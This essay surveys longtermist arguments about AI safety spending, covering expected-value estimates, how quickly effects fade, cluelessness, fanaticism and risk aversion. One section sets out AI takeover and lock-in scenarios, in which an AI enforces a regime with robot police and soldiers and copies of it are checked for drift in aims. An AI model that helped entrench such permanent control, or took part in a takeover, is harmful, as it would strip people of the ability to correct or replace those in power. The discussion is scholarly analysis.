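Greaves and MacAskill begin with the number of people who might live in the future. If humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with ten billion lives each century, 10^14 people are still to come. If it settles the Milky Way, the number could be 10^36. Even a 0.01 percent chance of settling the galaxy adds 10^32 lives to the expected total. Their main estimate is 10^24, which they consider low. They also try 10^18, and 10^14 for readers who rule out both space settlement and conscious machines.

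They then argue that some present acts predictably change how good this future is. A *persistent state* is one that the world is very unlikely to leave once it enters it. Extinction is the clearest example, and survival may be another. If the world is about to settle into one of two persistent states, an act that shifts the odds has an effect that lasts as long as the states do.

Greaves and MacAskill compare the long-run benefits with those of the best near-term spending. Malaria bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they assume a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of well-targeted work would prevent 1 percent of such catastrophes. On those assumptions, each $100 lowers the probability of such a catastrophe by one in a trillion.

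| Lives gained per $100 | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 future lives | 10^14 future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Health systems able to stop pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

If the future holds only 10^14 lives, AI work is the only long-term option that still beats bednets, but it has the weakest evidence. The 0.1 percent risk estimate is cautious, since a survey of 352 AI researchers gave a median of 5 percent. But nobody has measured how much of the risk $1 billion would remove. If the risk were 0.001 percent and $1 billion removed 0.001 percent of it, $100 would gain only 0.001 lives. Greaves and MacAskill call that combination unreasonable but accept that the point is contentious. Their figure also dates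 from 2021, when the only major foundation focused on AI risk spent less than $30 million a year on it. AI safety charities now spend about $1 billion a year, so another billion would probably achieve less than it would have then.

The argument also needs a pure time preference of zero or very close to it. It depends less on the impersonal view than it may seem. A vast population might exist with or without an AI takeover or a permanent dictatorship, so the question would be how well people live in each case, and some versions of the person-affecting view allow that comparison.

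### How quickly effects fade

The future may be enormous, but people's influence over it may fade faster than the population grows. If the expected difference an act makes halves every century and the population stays constant, the act's total effect is only twice its effect in the first century, even if humanity lasts a billion years.

Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), tests whether growth could make up for the fading. His example compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing human extinction would have an expected value of

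p × ∫ V(t) × e^(−rt) dt.

p is the increase in the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, and t is the number of years after that. V(t) is how much better year t is if civilisation exists. The rate r is the expected number of events per year that would cancel this difference. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the grant helped to save, or another intelligent species might evolve or arrive from elsewhere, so that there would have been a civilisation anyway.

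Tarsney deliberately picks a very low value for p, the amount by which spending a million dollars raises humanity's chance of survival. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on survival for a thousand years, that chance would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10^−14.

If humanity stays on Earth and life remains about as good as it is now, civilisation produces 6 billion years of healthy life each year. The grant's share is 0.00012 healthy years annually, so the difference would have to last about 83 million years to match the public health programmes. Research is therefore better only if r is below about 0.000000012 a year.

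If humanity instead spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people around each star, the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time until the galaxy is full. Research is then better if r is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3 percent a century. The last two columns give the value of the research as a multiple of the value of the public health programmes:

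| Average time before an event cancels the difference | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles space |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

If civilisation settles space, a difference that lasts ten times as long can be worth 10,000 times as much, because civilisation also grows about a thousand times larger in that time. But if r is one in 100,000, nearly all of the benefit comes within the first one or two million years. Tarsney suggests that longtermists should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

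The result is just as sensitive to p. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI imply that spending $1 million reduces the risk by one in 100 million, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's p. At that value, research is better even if humanity never leaves Earth, as long as r is below 0.006 a year, meaning that the difference would need to last only about 170 years on average after the first thousand. People who disagree about the far future may therefore be disagreeing about how much today's safety research achieves.

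Uncertainty about r strengthens the case for longtermism, because most of the expected value comes from the cases where effects last. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles space and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is one in a million or lower. These cases alone give the research at least 47 times the expected value of the public health programmes, even with Tarsney's tiny p. The conclusion then depends on a one-in-a-million possibility, and not everyone thinks such unlikely possibilities should decide what to do.

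### When high risk makes safety worth less

Many people who want more work on extinction risk also think the risk is high. Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such pessimism undermines the claim that reducing the risk is astronomically valuable.

If the chance of extinction is 20 percent in every century, humanity can expect 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 more centuries after this one. Removing this century's risk would guarantee that humanity reaches the next century, after which it could again expect four more, so the total would rise from 4 to 5. If the risk is only 0.1 percent a century, removing this century's share raises the total from 999 to 1,000. The gain is one century in both cases, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth always gains a tenth of a century. Removing one percentage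 point of this century's risk gains 0.05 centuries if the risk is 20 percent a century, but 0.5 centuries if it is 2 percent.

This problem remains even if later centuries are much better than this one. If a century's value grows with the square of its distance from now, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth this century is worth 4.5 present-day centuries. The same proportional cut is worth nearly 50,000 if the risk is 0.2 percent. If value does not grow, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth in every century is worth only five ninths of a present-day century.

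The value returns if the danger soon passes, as the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped when he called the present a "time of perils". The table gives the number of centuries gained by cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent:

| Centuries at 20 percent risk, including this one | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
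| 10 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |

Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so soon. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser and more united. Thorstad replies that the largest countries each already have more than 15 percent of the world's people, so uniting all countries would multiply the number of people each government protects by far less than a thousand, while the argument requires a thousandfold fall in risk. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has a model in which richer societies gain less from extra consumption and so spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that the model ties danger to consumption, when the main dangers come from new technology, and that countries tend to spend too little on protection that benefits everyone.

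These are good reasons not to assume that the risk will fall. But Thorstad explicitly sets aside the possibility that AI ends the danger, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single body able to manage the risk. If most of the risk arrives with transformative AI and passes soon afterwards, the perilous period may end within a century. By Thorstad's formula, if one dangerous century is followed by a risk of 0.1 percent per century, the same cut in risk is worth 20 centuries.

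The cut can be very valuable even if we aren't confident that the danger will pass. With a 10 percent chance of the best case in the table, it is worth 16 centuries on average, which is 160 times what it would be worth if the risk never fell.

Even if the risk is constant, safety work could still be a good use of money. Suppose that $1 billion would cut a 20 percent risk this century by a hundredth, to 19.8 percent. The expected gain is a hundredth of a century's worth of lives, or 100 million if ten billion people live each century. Each $100 would then gain 10 lives, 400 times as many as it would save if spent on bednets. Thorstad's argument removes the astronomical estimates of value, but whether safety work beats the alternatives still depends on how much risk the money removes.

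### Whether AI could make a regime or its values permanent

Outcomes other than extinction may also last. Will MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that advanced AI could make laws, rulers and values last about as long as civilisation does. Past rulers grew old and died, and couldn't control what the next generation believed or how later officials used their institutions.

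A dominant power could train an AI to enforce a constitution and give it control over robot police and soldiers. The power could store copies of the AI in many places and check later versions against the original for changes in their aims. Rulers might also live indefinitely or design new people, most of them digital, to share their values. Even rival powers might reach a permanent balance if star systems were much easier to defend than to attack, since whoever settled them first could keep them.

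A regime might gain lasting control in stages, securing its power for 10 years, using that time to secure 20 more, then 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the regime has a 10 percent chance of failing in each period, and each period is twice as long as the one before, it has a 35 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 17 percent chance of lasting more than a million. If it had the same 10 percent chance of failing every decade, it would almost certainly fall within a few centuries. The result therefore depends on the doubling assumption, which is questionable because a government that is secure for 10 years does not always find a way to secure the next 20.

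MacAskill thinks that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the long-run future will be, and that most of this third is unrelated to extinction or AI takeover. This is his personal judgement, not the output of a model.

The obvious reason to doubt that present actions have large and foreseeable effects on the far future is that almost nothing in history has stayed fixed for long. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball is also unpredictable until it drops into a slot. The comparison shows that constant change can end, but gives no reason to expect it to end soon. Lock-in would require an AI that keeps the same aims as it learns, and developers can't yet reliably set the aims of their models.

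Tarsney suspects that changes to values and institutions are easier to reverse than extinction, and more likely to happen later anyway. If so, they have a higher r and a lower long-run value. Lock-in would change this, but only for reforms that survive until it happens. A reform with a 5 percent yearly chance of reversal has a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years but only an 8 percent chance of lasting fifty. This gives anyone who wants to influence what gets locked in a reason to act shortly before it happens. It also means that reforms under way now would be more valuable if transformative AI came early. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may turn out to have shaped the far future, if their country wins the race to superintelligence and builds liberal ideas into permanent institutions.

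Some people accept that preventing extinction has lasting effects but think nobody can foresee how to improve a future in which civilisation survives. MacAskill objects that if humans died out, another species on Earth might build a civilisation, and if none did, aliens might eventually settle this part of space. He gives each a chance of roughly one half. If such replacements would be as good as humanity, preventing extinction is worth about 75 percent less than it would be if nothing replaced humanity.

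After a takeover, an AI would probably build a civilisation of its own, so anyone who thinks AI takeover would be bad in the long run must believe that one kind of civilisation is predictably worse than another. MacAskill sees no strong reason to accept that judgement while refusing to judge whether American or Chinese dominance would be better. A sceptic can answer that two human societies have far more in common with each other than with an AI. That makes the judgement about AI takeover easier, though it is still a judgement about the quality of distant futures.

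### What forecasts over decades have shown

There is little direct evidence of how well people can forecast the distant future. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Participants had estimated the chance that particular countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and, in 1997, the chance that particular borders would change. The researchers chose these slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a "sporting chance".

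The forecasts were graded with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and everyone else 0.057. Over 10 and 25 years, the specialists also clearly beat a rule that assigned every country the average rate of change, even though that rule used the actual rate, which nobody could have known beforehand. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and others 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. As forecasts looked further ahead, errors about borders also grew 2.5 times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons.

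So expertise can help over 25 years, at least on some questions. But the 1988 group had only four nuclear specialists and the 1997 group had 11. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65 percent of their answers were zero. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb by 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been nuclear war.

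Older predictions add little evidence, because many are too vague to score. Open Philanthropy notes that even precise ones can be impossible to check, for instance when nobody reliably measures the relevant quantity any more. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. *Bridging Data and Humanity* summarises work by the economists David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt, who see incomplete data and nonlinear change as major obstacles to forecasting over decades or centuries. Shorter tests don't make up for this lack of evidence, because people's accuracy on three-year questions, including those about AI, had no clear link with their views on long-run extinction.

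Forecasting the effect of an act is harder than forecasting an event, because it requires comparing what happens with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. This is why longtermists rely so heavily on persistent states. We can safely predict that a species that dies out this century will still be extinct in the year 3026, even though nobody can predict the politics of that year. It is harder to forecast whether a grant made now reduces the chance of extinction in the coming decades, and the evidence on 25-year forecasts is somewhat relevant to that question.

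### When nobody can tell whether an act is good on balance

Even a trivial choice may have enormous consequences. Going shopping on Tuesday instead of Wednesday may delay a stranger by a minute. That delay could change which child the stranger later conceives, and so who is alive centuries from now. Hilary Greaves argued in a 2016 paper, *Cluelessness*, that such effects need not prevent anyone from making a decision. There is no more reason to expect the better outcome from Tuesday than from Wednesday, so the unknown effects cancel out in an expected-value calculation.

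Possible long-run effects don't cancel out so neatly when there are substantial reasons to expect both good and bad ones, a situation Greaves calls complex cluelessness. The ability to deflect asteroids could save humanity from an impact, but Thorstad notes that leading researchers on extinction risk oppose developing it because mining or military use would be more likely to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it. AI safety research could similarly prevent a takeover, or make developers confident enough to launch a dangerous system sooner.

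One response is to replace a single probability with a range. Suppose an act will either add a million units of good in the far future or remove a million, and the evidence supports any probability of the good outcome from 45 to 55 percent. The expected effect then ranges from a loss of 100,000 units to a gain of 100,000. A guaranteed benefit of 10 units this year is too small to settle whether the act is good on balance.

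Andreas Mogensen's argument in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) uses a plausible rule for cases where the evidence supports only a range of probabilities. The rule lets people choose any option unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range. If the distant effects of all charities are uncertain enough, a donor who cares about everyone equally may then give to a charity that grants the wishes of sick children in rich countries instead of one that prevents malaria. Most effective altruists would reject that conclusion, but it is hard to say which step in the reasoning is wrong.

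Greaves and MacAskill reply that the range for AI safety isn't so wide. They think it would be too pessimistic to say that money meant to make AI safer is no more likely to succeed than to make things worse. With stakes this large, a chance slightly better than even is enough. In the example, a 50.1 percent chance of the good outcome gives the act an expected value of 2,000 units. The dispute is over whether anyone has good enough evidence to distinguish 50.1 percent from 49.9.

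Unawareness is a more basic problem, because people cannot assign probabilities to possibilities that have never occurred to them. Greaves and MacAskill imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wants to improve the far future and might have spread Christianity by force, without considering that science could matter more. Greaves and MacAskill suggest adding a category for everything one hasn't thought of and then calculating as usual. They also argue that discovering a better option later wouldn't make it irrational to choose the best one known now.

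Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written a series of essays on unawareness, doubts that this works. The extra category needs an expected value, but any number seems arbitrary. Suppose a grant's known effects add up to 10 units and its unknown effects could be anywhere from −50 to 50. Setting the unknown effects to zero assumes that the good and bad ones cancel out, which nobody can know without being aware of them. In his view, concern for everyone who will ever live may give people no reason to prefer one act to another.

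People who accept this could, for example, invest in research or save money for successors who will know more. Greaves and MacAskill think these options make the longtermist case much stronger, because it then fails only if nobody is ever likely to find a useful way to improve the far future. They calculate that even a 90 percent chance of a fund falling into the wrong hands within a century amounts to only about 2 percent a year, which is less than investments may earn. But saving also has unforeseen effects, and people in 2126 may be just as unaware as we are of what matters in 3000.

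Another option is to set aside the effects that nobody can assess and act on the rest. This would restore the case for bednets, and it matches how most people make decisions. It also means ignoring consequences that may be far larger than the ones counted. That seems defensible if the ignored effects give no guidance, but not if they are merely hard to estimate.

Few decisions about AI depend only on effects in the far future. Someone who is clueless about the year 3000 can still support spending far more on safety than governments do now, for the sake of people already alive. Cluelessness matters more for choices whose main benefits come later, such as delaying the launch of superintelligence by decades or creating a fund meant to last for centuries.

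## Whether small chances of vast outcomes should steer decisions

A donor may be confident that AI safety research does more good than harm, yet think it almost certain that one grant will change nothing. In an expected-value calculation, high enough stakes can make up for a tiny chance of success. Suppose a grant has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^16 future lives. Without discounting, its expected value is ten million lives, 10,000 times that of a project that is sure to save 1,000 people. But a donor who chooses the grant will almost certainly achieve nothing, and the 1,000 people the other project would have saved will die.

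In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) gives an example with an even smaller probability. One donation, to a malaria charity, has a 90 percent chance of saving ten children, which is worth 630 expected years of life. Another lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million billion. If humanity could otherwise last a billion years, the second donation is worth about 9,000 expected years of life.

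*Fanaticism* is the view that a chance of a vast enough good beats a certain modest one, however small the chance. There is a strong argument for it that doesn't assume we should maximize expected value, though many people find the view absurd.

### A chain of small trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9 percent chance of ten years, then for one with a 99.8 percent chance of 100 years, and so on. Each trade looks like an improvement, because the new ticket offers ten times as many years and is only 0.1 percent less likely to work. But after 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years and has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

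Anyone who wants to avoid this result has to give up one of two plausible principles. The first is transitivity, which says that if C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A. Few philosophers want to abandon it, because someone with circular preferences might pay for a series of trades that ends where it began. The second is that a large enough prize can always make up for a very slight loss of probability. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* admits that denying this second principle may seem a minor sacrifice, and so offers further arguments.

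The chain also isn't enough to justify the donor's choice in the first example, because someone could accept all of the devil's trades and still refuse ones that offer much smaller gains. It takes about 20,700 of the devil's trades to bring the probability down to one in a billion, and together they multiply the prize by 10^20,700. Giving up 1,000 certain lives for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^16 is like making the same number of trades for only 0.14 percent more lives each time.

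### The trouble with accepting fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas show that, on weak further assumptions, people who accept fanaticism about finite goods must prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. In Wilkinson's main example, $2,000 can prevent one death from malaria or pay for research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives. A fanatic should fund it even if the chance is one in 10^100. By the same reasoning, preventing extinction would matter mainly because it preserves the chance of an infinite good.

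Expected value theory faces a further puzzle even if every prize is finite. The St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on forever. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. The theory therefore ranks the gamble above every result it could produce, which implies that someone who had just won a billion units should give them up to play again. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the evidence may leave humanity's future with no defined expected value. In that case, expected value theory can't rank any real option above another.

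Wilkinson nevertheless thinks people should distrust their dislike of fanaticism, because they judge small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. This is a good reason to doubt that intuition, but the same doubt applies to intuitions about the devil's offers, since nobody can imagine 10^50,000 years.

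The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people live only once and make too few choices for such gambles to be likely to succeed. Wilkinson replies that many people's choices together determine how well the world goes, so some gambles could succeed across all of them. But this would require an enormous number of people. If a million donors each took a separate one-in-a-billion gamble, there would be only about a one-in-a-thousand chance that any of them succeeded.

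### Ignoring very small probabilities

Monton proposes treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. But any outcome can be divided into less likely ones. Ten happy years, for example, could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any reasonable threshold, even if the chance of having ten happy years is 50%. Someone who ignored all of these possibilities would see no value in the ten years.

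Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking the possible results from worst to best and ignoring only those at either end, except to break ties. The threshold still produces strange choices. If a chance of creating 10^80 good lives falls just below the threshold, it is no better than a chance of creating one life that falls just above it, even if the two probabilities differ by a trillionth of a percent. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise version of the rule leads either back to fanatical choices or to circular preferences.

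### Putting a limit on value

Another response is that value has an upper limit. If no outcome can be worth more than a million times as much as saving 1,000 lives, then a one-in-a-billion chance of any outcome is worth at most a thousandth as much as saving them.

The limit also affects choices that involve no small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas describe two bets on a fair coin. The first gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If ten billion happy years already come very close to the limit, the first bet is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years.

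The good an act does would also depend on how close the world already is to the limit. If enough people lived happily in ancient Egypt or in another galaxy, saving a life today would add almost nothing. Wilkinson finds it absurd that a donor might need to study Egyptology before choosing a charity.

Wilkinson argues that everyone who rejects fanaticism faces a related problem. Suppose a donor would give up saving one person for a one-in-a-million chance of saving enough others, but would not give up saving 1,000 people for the same chance of saving any number. Multiplying both sides of the first choice by 1,000 then reverses the donor's preference, even though every life counts the same. The donor could avoid this by never giving up a certain benefit, however small, at those odds. But then there must be two almost equal probabilities, between one in a million and certainty, where the donor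 prefers a trivial benefit at the higher probability to any benefit, however large, at the lower one.

### Aversion to risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that allows people to give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. For a gamble with only two results, its value is

worst + r(p) × (best − worst),

where p is the probability of the better result and r is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) is p^1.5, an even chance of 100 units and otherwise nothing is worth 35 units instead of 50. Pettigrew calls this moderate risk aversion.

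With this attitude, the one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^16 people is worth only about 316 lives, and the donor should save the 1,000. But if the prize were 10^17 lives, the gamble would be worth about 3,162. Risk aversion of this kind raises the prize needed to justify the gamble but doesn't avoid fanaticism.

The effect of risk aversion on longtermist choices depends on which outcome is the worst. Buchak has argued that it strengthens the case for spending on preventing extinction, which is like buying insurance, but weakens the case for trying to create a wonderful future, which is more like buying a lottery ticket. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew, 2022), the worst outcome is instead a billion years of misery. The values below are in years of extremely happy life, and the last column applies the moderate attitude to risk.

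| Future | Value | Probability | Weight if risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10^11 | about 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

A charity that lowers the risk of extinction makes the other three futures proportionally more likely. In Pettigrew's example, it reduces the risk by one in 100,000, which raises expected value by about a billion years. But the risk-averse person gives the miserable future nearly five times as much weight as the happy one, even though the miserable future is a hundred times less likely. For this person, the charity makes things worse, and it would be better to support one that worked towards a painless end to humanity.

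Pettigrew suggests that even people who don't mind risk may have to accept this, because they are choosing on behalf of others. If three of eight climbers roped together want to turn back from a dangerous stretch, the leader should turn back, even though the other five would go on. This reasoning is harder to apply to the far future, where the choice affects which people will exist.

Many readers will take the conclusion as proof that one of the assumptions is wrong, and Pettigrew doesn't say whether they are right. The result holds even if the probability of extinction changes a lot, but it is sensitive to the probability of long misery. If that probability were below about one in 24 million, instead of one in ten million, this risk-averse person should support the charity that prevents extinction. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of three. Pettigrew also finds that,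 at this level of risk aversion, the advice soon reverses if the charity improves the future as well as making it more likely. So risk aversion is a reason to work on preventing terrible futures, such as a permanent and cruel dictatorship, but it is weak support for hastening extinction.

### How background uncertainty can favour a gamble

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) looks for a rule for accepting reasonable gambles without accepting every extreme one. One option *stochastically dominates* another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Almost everyone agrees that a dominant option is better, whatever their attitude to risk.

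Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a 10 percent chance of saving 20,000. If these are the only lives that matter, neither option dominates, because the first is more likely to save at least 1,000 people but has no chance of saving 20,000. But the total value of the world also depends on many things the donor doesn't control, such as how many people will live in the future.

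The certain rescue brings the world up to a given total if it would otherwise fall short by up to 1,000 lives. The gamble does so if the shortfall is up to 20,000 lives and the gamble succeeds, which has a 10% chance. If all shortfalls in that range are about equally likely, the gamble is 0.1 × 20 = 2 times as likely to make the difference. If this holds for every total, the gamble dominates. *Layman’s Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* explains that the supposed gamble is then better across the board than the supposed guarantee.

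Tarsney argues that dominance does not generally require people to accept the most extreme gambles. Suppose the uncertainty about everything else spans only ten billion lives. A one-in-a-billion gamble can then make the difference at most one time in a billion, however large the prize, while saving 1,000 people makes the difference about one time in ten million. The gamble on 10^16 lives dominates only if the uncertainty extends far beyond 10^16 lives.

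This avoids an arbitrary threshold, but it makes the choice depend on uncertainty about distant events that the donor can't affect, much as in Wilkinson's Egyptology objection. It also doesn't help someone who cares only about the difference they make. In later work, Tarsney considers a middle position, which *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes as permissivism. On this view, people can have incomplete preferences, so they need not be either fanatical or anti-fanatical.

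### How far AI decisions depend on this

The risk to humanity as a whole is not tiny. If the surveyed AI researchers' median of 5 percent were the chance that everyone dies, the expected loss would be 400 million of the eight billion people now alive. A government can act on such a risk without accepting fanaticism or counting anyone not yet born. A leading developer may also have a large influence. In the earlier illustration of Bostrom's model, waiting a few years more than halved the risk from launching.

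The chance that one donor makes the difference is far smaller. If the risk is 5 percent and $1 billion of work removes a hundredth of it, as Greaves and MacAskill assume, a $1 million share lowers the risk by one in two million. That would save 4,000 present lives on average, compared with 250 if the money bought bednets at $4,000 per life saved. Safety work would be the better choice unless it were less than a sixteenth as effective as assumed. This comparison doesn't depend on astronomical numbers, but the donor still has to care about a chance of one in two million.

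A donor who ignored chances below one in 100,000 would refuse to contribute. If a thousand such donors refused, they would together forgo the reduction in risk that $1 billion could buy. That reduction is one in 2,000, which none of them would ignore if they were deciding as a group. They could avoid this by considering their combined effect, but it isn't clear who belongs in the group, and with enough members almost nothing falls below the threshold. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023) argues that longtermism survives even if people ignore tiny probabilities.

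Some donors dislike the thought of achieving nothing. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* distinguishes this from a wish to avoid the worst outcomes for the world, and points out that it also matters what counts as making a difference. A grant that lowers the chance of catastrophe has achieved something if a lower chance is valuable in itself, but almost certainly nothing if only an averted catastrophe counts. A donor who takes the second view will prefer bednets, even while agreeing that governments should spend heavily on AI safety.

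Fanaticism becomes decisive when almost all of the benefit comes from unlikely, enormous futures, as in Tarsney's comparison of extinction research with public health spending. A funder can check for this by repeating the calculation and counting only present people and their children. If the ranking stays the same, the funder does not need to resolve the philosophical dispute.

### When people cannot agree on probabilities

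All the rules so far need probabilities, but people planning for AI may not agree on any. One alternative is *minimax regret*. A plan's regret in a given scenario is how much worse it does than the best plan for that scenario, and the rule is to choose the plan with the smallest worst-case regret.

Suppose a foundation can either prepare fast, by funding work that is useful at once, or build slowly, by training people and founding institutions. These invented figures show how much good each plan does:

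| | AI arrives within five years | AI arrives later | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare fast | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Build slowly | 20 | 80 | 40 |

Preparing fast causes no regret if AI arrives early and 30 units if it arrives late. Building slowly causes 40 units of regret if AI arrives early and none if it arrives late. The rule therefore favours preparing fast.

On Ord's timelines, the chance of early arrival is about 20 percent. Preparing fast then has an expected value of 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 50 = 52, while building slowly has 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 80 = 68. Building slowly is therefore the better choice by expected value, although preparing fast is better by regret. The two rules agree only if the chance of early arrival is above 43 percent.

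With two plans and two possible dates, minimax regret always gives the same answer as treating both dates as equally likely, so it ignores any evidence that one is more likely. People who disagree within limits can do better by applying the rule to their forecasts instead of to the dates. On Kokotajlo's March timelines, which give roughly even odds, preparing fast yields 55 expected units and building slowly yields 50. The foundation loses 16 expected units if it prepares fast and Ord is right, but only 5 if it builds slowly and Kokotajlo is right, so minimax regret now favours building slowly.

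The foundation could also split its money. If results are proportional to spending, putting 57 percent into preparing fast limits the worst-case regret to about 17 units, which is one way to justify hedging across dates.

An option that nobody chooses can also change the decision. Suppose the foundation could put everything into an endowment, which produces no benefit if AI arrives early and 100 units of benefit if it arrives late. Worst-case regret then rises to 50 for preparing fast, stays at 40 for building slowly, and is 60 for the endowment. Adding the endowment therefore makes the foundation switch from preparing fast to building slowly.

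Minimax regret does not protect against fanaticism either. The rule ignores probabilities, so a one-in-a-billion scenario with 10^16 lives at stake would dominate the choice as soon as a planner included it. The planner therefore has to decide which scenarios are likely enough to include, which requires a threshold for small probabilities.
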